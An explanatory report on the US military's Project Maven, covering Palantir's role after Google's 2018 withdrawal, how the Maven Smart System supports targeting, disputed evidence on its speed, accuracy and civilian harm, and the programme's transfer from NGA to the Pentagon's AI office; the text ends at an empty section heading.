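# Palantir and Project Maven after Google's 2018 withdrawal

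## How Palantir came into Project Maven

Project Maven is a US military programme that applies artificial intelligence (AI) to intelligence work, at first to drone video and later to choosing and striking targets. The Department of Defense began it in April 2017. Google worked on it from that September until March 2019 and left after protests by its employees. Palantir Technologies, a data-analysis company backed by the CIA, joined in 2018 and became the main builder of the Maven Smart System (MSS), the map-based software that every US combatant command now uses. Google was meant to do two jobs on Maven, and Palantir took over one of them, so the statement often made in news reports that Palantir replaced Google is about half right.

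### Origins of the programme

The military had more drone video than its analysts could watch. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that a single drone of the kinds then flying against the Islamic State produced many terabytes of data a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock could study only a fraction of it. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), adding another 1,000 analysts to solve the problem would not have been realistic.

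Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer at the Pentagon, proposed using computer vision instead, which is AI that finds and labels objects, such as vehicles, in images and video. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, liked the idea and asked for a demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, which was enough to impress Work. This story comes from *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), which is the fullest account of these years. Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, conducted hundreds of interviews and spoke to Cukor every Friday for a year. Her sources are mostly people who ran or used the programme, and Kraus warns that readers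 may wonder whether she sometimes received a curated view of it.

Work signed the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), on 26 April 2017. He created the team that would run Maven, placed it under the undersecretary of defense for intelligence and had it report directly to him. Its first task was to automate part of the monitoring of drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State, in 90-day development rounds. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan became its director, and Cukor, its chief, ran it day to day until late 2021. In a Department of Defense article from the first year, Cukor said the immediate goal was to recognise 38 classes of object.

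The memo describes Project Maven as an aid to overworked analysts. But Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to target people and objects, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from Manson's book.

The Maven team sent its first algorithms to US special operators in Somalia by the end of 2017, but the operators found them useless and disconnected them. The algorithms judged each frame of video separately, so the labels flickered on and off. Even after a Maven contractor persuaded the operators to try again, more than half of the detections were wrong. Maven still reached over 60 sites in 2018. It had no display of its own, which gave Palantir an opening. At most sites, the detections appeared in whatever program the unit already used to view its drone footage.

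### Palantir before Maven

Palantir sold software that joins data from many sources so an analyst can search and map it in one place. Cukor had wanted such a tool for years. In Afghanistan a few months after the September 2001 attacks, he had kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and drawn the links between them in PowerPoint. He first visited Palantir in about 2009, after a junior Marine introduced him, and in 2011 he helped bring its platform to US forces in Afghanistan. It had 250 users within eight weeks. They used it to track information that might relate to the making of roadside bombs, from fingerprints to weather patterns. Kraus relates that the combined data showed at one point that US forces had raided the same location at least 20 times.

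Palantir was less well regarded in Washington than in the field. It courted front-line officers rather than senior leaders, and often hired from the middle ranks. In 2016 it sued the Army for the chance to win data-analysis contracts. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the suit got Palantir the contracts it wanted but created a lot of ill will.

### Google's contract and exit

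But Cukor wanted Google for Maven. He tried to get DeepMind and then Google Brain, the company's leading AI laboratories, and failed with both. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, took the work. The contract began in September 2017 and ran for 18 months. Google held it through ECS Federal, a Virginia company that dealt with the Pentagon on its behalf. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had chosen this arrangement to conceal its part. Executives later told staff that the project was worth "only" $9 million, but leaked messages showed that they hoped for $250 million a year.

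After news of the contract came out in March 2018, Google employees petitioned the company to cancel it and give up "warfare technology". About 4,000 people signed the petition and about a dozen resigned, according to Best Practice AI's *The US Department of Defense aims at increasing drone effectiveness*. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told her staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", Fortune (2018) reported. Google then published a set of AI principles. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative* summarizes them as a promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Google dropped that commitment less than seven years later.

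Google and the Pentagon had both described the work as sorting video. Manson now thinks the protesters were right to be suspicious, since the team was already trying to put AI on drones and perhaps on missiles. Google never ruled out all military work. Its senior vice-president Kent Walker wrote in 2019 that the company was still exploring projects with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and health care.

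### What passed from Google to Palantir

Cukor had wanted Google to supply computer-vision algorithms that would label what appeared in drone footage. He had also wanted what Manson calls a "Google Earth for war", a digital map on which an officer could click a dot to see its coordinates and the intelligence attached to it. Google delivered algorithms, but when it decided not to renew its contract, Cukor knew that he would never get the map.

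Cukor telephoned Palantir and asked Aki Jain, one of its early engineers, for a meeting. Palantir did not want to build what its people saw as a fancy user interface, and it insisted on a part in analysing the data. Cukor persuaded the company to take part, and over six months Palantir and several competitors developed pilots. The Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, a large military research contractor, was also involved. Some of the competitors dropped out, and Palantir's prototype largely prevailed. By Kraus's account, this work began in 2018, so for some months Palantir was developing its platform while Google was still supplying algorithms to Maven.

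People involved still disagree about how open the contest was. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor had probably always expected Palantir to win. She found that he spent hours at the company's offices on Friday nights. Some colleagues accused him of favouring Palantir. He strongly disputes this, and as far as Manson knows, nobody upheld an accusation against him. He never went to work for Palantir and now works at the bank J.P. Morgan. He says he believed in the technology, which he had seen working in Afghanistan.

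Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the company's contract ended in 2019 as a result of the protest. The Maven team kept using them for most of a year afterwards, with another company maintaining them. In a 2019 email obtained by The Intercept, Walker told staff that an unnamed technology company was taking over the work and would run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, and that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. This was probably the same company that Kraus mentions without naming. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work.

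If any firm took over Google's work on video analysis, Microsoft has a better claim than Palantir. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who runs the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, examined federal subcontract records in *Easy as PAI* (Poulson, 2021). He found that Microsoft had received $31.6 million on three Maven contracts, more than any other subcontractor, partly for machine learning on full-motion video, the work Google had given up. Clarifai, a smaller computer-vision company, had received over $25 million for work that included facial recognition. According to Data Center Dynamics, Microsoft's payments began in 2019, and payments to Amazon Web Services, worth about $20 million, began in 2020. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) therefore calls it "questionable" to say that Palantir took over the project from Google.

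His objection holds for the programme as a whole, but less well for the display. Palantir took over a role there that Cukor had meant for Google, and it did so because Google was leaving. The display also turned out to be the more valuable role, since every other firm's detections had to pass through it to reach a commander.

### The contracting route

Palantir's arrival is hard to trace in documents because Maven bought most of its technology indirectly. Two Army bodies did the buying for the Maven team. Army Contracting Command signed and administered the contracts through its centre at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, while the Army Research Laboratory sought proposals from industry and supervised the daily work. The contracts went mainly to ECS Federal as prime contractor, which was responsible to the government for the whole job and paid other companies to do parts of it. ECS had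 filled this role since September 2017 and had earned more than $364 million from three contracts by the time Bloomberg Government published *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*. Dozens of firms joined Maven through ECS, so Google's use of the same route was normal, even if Google also wanted secrecy.

Palantir dates its involvement to 2018, when it "first partnered with the Army Research Lab", according to its press release *U.S. Army Research Lab Expands Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Contract*. The release does not give the form of the partnership, which was most likely a subcontract. Poulson (2022), in *Data Fusion, “Publicly Available Information”, and Project Maven*, lists Palantir among more than 20 subcontractors on an ECS contract code-named KUBERA, alongside Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the data-labelling company Scale AI. He also found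 Palantir on two related ECS contracts for collecting publicly available information on an Army network.

ECS probably won KUBERA in September 2018, about three months after Greene's announcement and six months before Google's contract ran out. KUBERA's contract number belongs to fiscal year 2018, which ended on 30 September, and the Pentagon's inspector general dates the first of the Maven awards he reviewed to September 2018. Poulson's list does not show when Palantir joined KUBERA or for how much money.

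### The inspector general's review

From October 2020 to October 2021, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General, examined these arrangements. Its report, *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), covers four contracts and one cooperative agreement from September 2018 to February 2020, none of them with Palantir. Three of the contracts were with ECS Federal, one was with MORSE Corporation, and the cooperative agreement was with Carnegie Mellon University.

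The inspectors found that officials monitored all five awards in line with federal rules, met the contractors every week and inspected the algorithms after each round of testing. But the Maven team had never formally written down how it did this. Its measures and procedures were provisional, because AI development moved too fast for the Pentagon's usual methods and the team was inventing new ones as it went. The inspectors saw a risk that supervision would lapse as the programme grew and people left, and that other offices buying AI would learn nothing from Maven's experience. They recommended that the team's chief put the procedures in writing. He supplied a set of documents after a discussion in October 2021, and the inspectors closed the recommendation.

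The review covered how officials monitored contracts after signing them, not how they chose the winners, so it cannot settle the complaints of favouritism. It does show that much depended on Cukor, the chief of the Maven team, whom the contracting officer had appointed as technical monitor for all five awards. A technical monitor checks whether a contractor has delivered what it promised. Because the process was undocumented and centred on him, outsiders have little to examine, even if everyone in it acted properly.

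### Gaps in the record

No public document gives the date, value or terms of Palantir's first Maven contract. It is also unclear whether the six-month pilot ran under KUBERA or another agreement. The federal spending database that Poulson used leaves out "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes, so a pilot run under one would not have appeared there. Palantir appears as a prime contractor from 29 September 2020, when a Maven contract worth $91.2 million began. Palantir announced it in October 2020 as a two-year research contract with the Army Research Laboratory, under which its software would combine data and prepare it for training AI models.

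Maven's budget is classified, and for years the Pentagon has exempted the programme from journalists' Freedom of Information Act requests. About three years after his first report, Poulson found that the Pentagon had also deleted public entries for about $200 million of related contracts (*Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*). These included a $142 million ECS contract for drone and satellite surveillance and a $52 million contract for the Army network on which Palantir had been a subcontractor.

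The public first learned of Palantir's role from a leak in December 2019, when a person familiar with the project told Business Insider that Palantir was building AI to analyse drone video. Inside the company, where staff avoid naming clients, the work was called "Tron", after the 1982 film. By then Palantir had been involved for a year or more. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) repeated the story the same day and said that Palantir had filled the void Google left. The leak suggests a role closer to Google's than the one Manson describes. But it rests on a single anonymous source, who could easily have described a platform for displaying and managing AI detections as AI that analyses video. Palantir may also have done some of both, since it had insisted on a share of the data analysis.

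### Did Maven revive Palantir?

Manson writes that Palantir was "on the way out" at the Pentagon before Maven gave it a contract, and that it "arguably owes its rebirth to Drew Cukor". One former member of the team told her that Maven's support "brought Palantir back to life".

The Army's purchases are evidence against the strongest version of this claim. In 2019 the Army picked Palantir to rebuild its main battlefield-intelligence network, an award that could be worth more than $800 million over ten years, according to MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*. That business grew out of the 2016 lawsuit and had no obvious connection to Maven. With such a contract, Palantir was not about to disappear from the Pentagon. Manson herself told Hendrix that Maven brought in little money at first. Procurement data compiled by Tech Inquiry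 showed Palantir as a modest defence contractor, well behind Microsoft and Amazon and behind the Johns Hopkins laboratory it had competed with.

The claim is more convincing if it concerns access. The Army network would have kept Palantir inside one service, whereas Maven gave it a place in a programme that reported to the Pentagon's leadership and was meant to serve all the services. Cukor also warned Palantir's executives that people in the department found them extremely arrogant. Jain then went on what he called a listening tour, though others remember it as an apology tour. Even Palantir's supporters in the Pentagon had to ask it to stop putting its branding on Maven documents. Relations slowly improved, and in 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began to test whether the new platform could help it choose targets.

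## How the Maven Smart System works and what it has achieved

MSS appears to its users as a map on a screen. It gathers data from sensors and intelligence databases, marks objects that AI has detected, and lets a user plan a strike, order it and watch the result without switching programs. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says it replaced several older systems. He has put the number at "eight or nine" and also at "six, eight, ten" (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). There is fairly good evidence that MSS makes targeting faster, much less about how accurate it is, and almost none that could settle whether it spares civilians or endangers them.

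### One target, step by step

The fullest public description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, Manson's book and unpublished Palantir documents. The example below uses an invented target, a missile launcher by a road, but its steps follow the demonstrations.

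1. Data comes in. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected MSS to 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since. Such sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. The software converts them to a common form and places them on the map. People decide which sources to connect.
2. A computer-vision model finds the launcher in satellite or drone imagery, and a yellow box appears around it on the screen. The model supplies a label for the object. It does not establish who is using the object or whether an attack on it would be lawful.
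3. An analyst looks at the image and confirms or rejects the label.
4. The user selects the launcher as a target. The software finds weapons and aircraft in the area that could strike it, and an algorithm ranks them by such things as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user compares the options and picks one.
5. The user orders the strike from the same screen.
6. Drones or other sensors send back pictures of the result. A person judges whether the weapon hit what it was meant to hit, and whether to strike again.

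A person makes every formal decision, but mostly about things the software has already picked out. According to Kraus, one officer described the third step to Manson as a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Brian Hudson argues in a commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), that someone who sees only a final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising independent judgment. The demonstrations do not show how long people take in combat, so it is unknown how often real MSS users are in this position. CSIS says the interface also holds information on civilian populations near a target, but the criteria CSIS lists for ranking strike options are all operational.

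General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and expected that "all this stuff will become automated". For now, Maven falls outside the United Nations' working definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers only systems that both select and strike targets.

### What the language models add

Computer vision can identify a truck in a picture, and large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, let users ask questions in ordinary English about many such detections at once. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that LLMs can process thousands of detections, find patterns over time, help an analyst interpret what an enemy intends and propose courses of action.

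In MSS the LLMs run through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. One tool, Maven Threads, answers questions about documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own data and tools, and Maven Logic lets users without programming skills build small LLM-powered functions. Another feature helps staff with the slow process of deciding which intelligence they may share with allies. Anthropic's Claude was the model behind these tools when CSIS wrote, though a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had made it uncertain whether Claude would stay in MSS.

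In 2023 Palantir published a demonstration of what it hoped to build, in which an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives several proposed plans and proceeds with part of one in the same window. By March 2026 Palantir was describing assistants that took in detections from other firms' AI and from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Hudson cites press reports that Maven and Claude together suggested coordinates and ranked targets in Iran.

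The LLM layer moves the software from finding things to suggesting what to do about them, which makes its output harder to check. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the picture inside it. To check a summary of several thousand detections, the analyst would have to go back through the detections, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Somalia, the exercises and Ukraine

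Special operators in Somalia at first disconnected the tool. Manson writes that the operational risks of mistakes there "weren't as high" as elsewhere, presumably meaning the risks to Americans. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration work, called the country "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts such as the one in Iraq. The team had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so poor results there were a bad sign for how the models would perform in places they had not been trained on.

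In one success that people still cite, an algorithm used during a live raid detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had spotted. But most detections were still wrong. In 2018 the team extended the algorithms to text, photographs, and footage from security cameras and surveillance balloons.

The 18th Airborne Corps' tests from 2020 differed in scale and purpose from Maven's earlier use in Somalia, where operators had used it to watch video. The corps, a headquarters that commands several Army divisions, wanted to know whether MSS could help it select targets and pass them to weapons, and it practised this in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In 2020, Maven also began training models on satellite photographs, because an enemy can shoot down or jam a drone more easily than a satellite.

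After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used the system to send the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest". Each gave an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location for something Ukraine might want to strike. The name and the imprecision helped the United States avoid appearing to fight Russia directly. After some early technical problems, the corps was sending points frequently by May, and the arrival of American HIMARS rocket launchers made them easier to act on. With Maven's help, the corps passed along 70 targets on some days and 267 on the busiest.

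Kraus calls Ukraine arguably Maven's breakthrough, and it clearly was one as a test of whether the system could work at scale. But the figure of 267 counts only messages sent, and does not show how many of those locations held a Russian target, how many Ukraine attacked, or how many it would have found anyway.

### How much faster

According to an assessment cited by CSIS, the 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 staff in the 2023 and 2024 exercises to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. That cell handled targets likely to move or disappear, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

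This is a large saving in labour, although the comparison is rough. The corps was in an exercise, where a wrong detection kills nobody, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. Communications and computing also improved over those twenty years for reasons unconnected with Maven. Cukor explains the gain by saying that people once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Those percentages sound like an impression rather than a measurement, but they suggest why a single map would allow so many fewer people to do the work.

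The combat figures come from the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says the United States used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed, but does not say which earlier campaign it is using for comparison. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the same number for the joint American and Israeli attack, so the figure may include targets that Israel struck. Stanley said in September that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). That is about 340 a day, or a third of the opening day's pace.

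None of these totals measures the software's own contribution, because the number of targets a military can strike also depends on its aircraft, its missiles and the target lists it drew up before the war. "Helped" could mean that MSS found a target, or only that an officer used it to assign an aircraft to a target already on file. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that LLMs added a further fivefold increase. CSIS repeats the claim but gives no measurements to support it.

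By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", but the war continued. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

### How accurate

Very few accuracy figures are public. The first generation of Maven models scored below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent, according to figures from Manson's book cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The best source for a comparison with people is Manson's February 2024 article for Bloomberg, in which the 18th Airborne Corps said that its soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, dropping below 30 per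 cent in snow.

Those results are nearly three years old, cover one kind of object and come from one unit. The models have probably improved a good deal since. CSIS writes that MSS's performance has advanced dramatically "by all accounts" since 2024, and that the system can speed up decisions without losing rigour or judgment, but it gives no newer accuracy figure for either claim.

The published accuracy scores measure only how well the model labels objects. Most of the dispute over civilian deaths concerns a different kind of error, such as when the model correctly labels a truck but the people using it wrongly judge the truck to be hostile. A better score would therefore leave most of that dispute unresolved.

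### Does better detection spare civilians?

Maven's defenders argue that militaries kill civilians because people miss things, and that machines miss less. In August 2021, during the American withdrawal, a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the programme. Another, who had seen US forces kill their own side by mistake in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot". A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven was critical to protecting civilians in war. By November 2026 the company had made civilian protection a theme of its marketing, as TIME reported in *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

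One Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this is too harsh, because software that spots a civilian a tired analyst missed could obviously save that person's life. But whether an extra detection saves lives depends on what the commander does next, since it can lead to a strike as well as prevent one.

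*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis published by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack in Syria in October 2019 that began with a Maven detection. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as a threat.

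Shabibi also looked for a wider pattern in Somalia, using Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before and after Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the results:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

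Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the toll would have risen from 25 to about 60. The remaining deaths, about 19, came from a higher average toll per strike.

The figures cannot show that Maven caused either change. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, stopped requiring near certainty that no civilian would be harmed, and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The Intercept (2019) had already linked civilian deaths to those looser rules before Maven's role was known. The operators in Somalia also disconnected Maven at first, so some of the strikes counted after its arrival probably did not involve it. Nobody outside the military can tell which ones, because the Pentagon rarely discloses where it used AI. Shabibi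 acknowledges these problems and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large sample.

The counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the collector changed partway through the "after" period. That page estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. Shabibi's two minimums add up to 104 in four years, which suggests that the analysis uses a broader definition of a US strike. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade.

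Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is sound. But such large changes in the rules could have hidden a reduction in harm as easily as an increase.

Even when officials acknowledge using AI, its role in a particular death can remain unclear. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven had helped identify targets for recent strikes in Iraq and Syria. The strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student whom Airwars identified. The Pentagon has admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes. But Central Command later said it "did not know" about the use of AI, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

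### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds, beside a military compound in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children. Erfan (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, reports at least 175 dead, and Iranian authorities have given figures from 155 to more than 175.

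Press accounts of the cause of the school strike rely on unnamed people familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that a US analyst had noticed in 2019 that a site listed as an Iranian naval facility was a school. The analyst recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the official database used to prepare strikes, so the correction never reached commanders. This account comes from a summary by the Russian broadcaster RT, which E. Pluribus Unum (2026) reposted as *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School*. The summary is a weak source for the details, but a news excerpt that LampLighter (2026) posted as *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe* also mentions a missed remark and unconnected intelligence systems.

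Bloomberg's September investigation added outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI to the list of causes. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that the cuts affected staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and that US personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school. Its headline overstates AI's role, since AI was one of several causes in the reported findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

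Palantir's denial and the reports of overreliance could both be true. If the database listed a school as a naval facility, the error existed before MSS displayed anything, and software that worked perfectly would have passed it on. But people who trust the display, or who have hundreds of other targets to process that day, are less likely to check the target again. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. The reported gap is also awkward for Maven, because combining separate sources of intelligence was one of the main reasons for building MSS.

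The Pentagon has not publicly explained what part, if any, MSS played in the strike. Turse reported in March that an early military inquiry attributed the strike to a "targeting error", though President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American. According to RT's summary, investigators finished their work in April. In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said leaders had held off on ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

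## The transfer to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the later move to the Pentagon's AI office

Two government offices have shared most of Project Maven since January 2023. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over the AI that detects objects in those images. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for the Maven Smart System (MSS), the software in which commanders see those objects. In March 2026 the Pentagon's leaders ordered NGA to hand its remaining duties for MSS to CDAO. NGA appears to have kept the imagery work.

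### What NGA received

In April 2022 Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, then NGA's director, told a conference in Denver that President Biden's 2023 budget would give the agency control of Maven's geospatial work, the part that draws intelligence from imagery and maps. Until then the undersecretary of defense for intelligence had run it. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's flagship AI effort, Project Maven, moves to NGA* (2022) quotes Sharp as saying that "labeled data, AI algorithms, test and evaluation capabilities, and the platform" would move. Labelled data are images in which people have marked the objects so that a model can learn to recognise them.

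Sharp's phrase "the platform" is unclear. He probably meant the computing infrastructure beneath Maven's tools, not the purchase of Palantir's software, which became CDAO's job. Palantir supported this reading in a 2024 press release that credited NGA's programme with the cloud infrastructure behind CDAO's work, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*.

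NGA had a reasonable claim to the work. According to C4ISRNET, Mark Munsell, an NGA data official, told reporters that most of Maven's activities involved geospatial intelligence and that NGA had supplied data to the companies building the algorithms from the start. He promised that development would not pause during the handover.

The handover started late. The 2023 fiscal year began on 1 October 2022 without a full budget, and Congress's stopgap held spending level and provided no money for new arrangements. Margaret Palmieri, CDAO's deputy chief, said that month that only the stopgap had prevented "the whole transition" (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). NGA took control in January 2023.

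According to CSIS, under the new arrangement NGA produced the computer-vision models, while CDAO paid for MSS licences and managed the functions that work on text. The undersecretary for intelligence also had certain duties. An officer looking at a yellow box around a vehicle was seeing the output of an NGA model in software that CDAO paid for. If the box was wrong, the fault could lie with NGA, CDAO or Palantir, which joined the pieces together.

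Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who succeeded Sharp, said publicly after four months in charge of the programme that Maven had made "significant technological strides" under NGA and had contributed to some of the country's most important operations. He gave no details, for security reasons. Munsell offered one example, which Courtney Albon reported for C4ISRNET in May 2023. NGA had not usually trained its models to recognise destroyed equipment, and the war in Ukraine had shown that it should. Without that training, a model will presumably keep identifying wrecked tanks as targets.

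NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's achievements progress towards models that "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The page gives no scores, so outsiders cannot check this. In the Army's figures from early 2024, soldiers were much better than Maven at identifying tanks, so human-level performance would be a large improvement.

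### Two programs of record

A program of record is a formally approved acquisition programme with its own line in the defence budget. Two parts of Maven have been put forward for this status, more than two years apart, and people often confuse them.

NGA Maven, the imagery part of Project Maven, became a program of record on 7 November 2023. Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023) says this followed nine months of writing requirements and obtaining approvals. The agency chose the Software Acquisition Pathway, a Pentagon procedure that lets a program buy and release software in frequent small steps.

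MSS did not gain the same status. The Pentagon still called it a "prototype" when it announced a large contract for it in May 2024. Palantir added to the confusion that year by saying in a press release that Project Maven as a whole had become a program of record at NGA.

On 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered in a four-page memo that MSS become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September, with a dedicated budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. He also gave CDAO 30 days to take over its oversight, according to CSIS. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that the memo contained almost two dozen instructions to particular officials, including orders to move the system's administration and support from NGA to CDAO. The undersecretary for research and engineering was to replace NGA as "authorizing official",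 the post that formally accepts the security risks of running a system on military networks. These instructions show that NGA had been running much of MSS, although it did not pay for the licences.

Feinberg's reason for the change was Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's plan to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services and allied forces. He called AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of the plan. He also told Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, to consider a new CJADC2 office as the permanent home for MSS, so its placement in CDAO may be temporary. Pentagon leaders have also floated an office that would combine MSS and Edge Data Mesh, another CDAO product, into a new platform.

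This gives MSS a central place in a plan that was poorly defined. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide CJADC2 and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. Without such goals, it will be hard to judge whether MSS has delivered what Feinberg wants.

### Whether the change was completed

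Management of MSS has moved to CDAO. By August 2026 the Pentagon had appointed a new program director for the system there, and in November *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) described it as "anchored" in that office.

There is no such evidence that MSS became a program of record on time, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced it. Eight days before the deadline, Harper described the change as something Feinberg had directed, and Vincent did the same eight weeks after the deadline. Some comments in the spring treated the matter as settled. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that MSS was "in as permanent a position as a program can get", but this was premature because the same article gave September as the target.

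CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that existing programmes, including MSS, will continue as before.

It is less clear what NGA kept than what it gave up. Manson told DefenseScoop that Feinberg's memo, as written, would "in theory" change nothing about NGA's part of Maven, but that she meant to check. An NGA spokesperson referred questions about the handover to the Pentagon, which declined to answer, citing operational security. NGA still lists Maven as an active programme on its web page and says that its detections feed several other platforms. The page also links to a report that the agency planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling data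 to train computer-vision models. NGA would hardly need that data if it were leaving the field, so it will most likely keep producing detections while CDAO manages the software that displays them.

### What the Pentagon has bought

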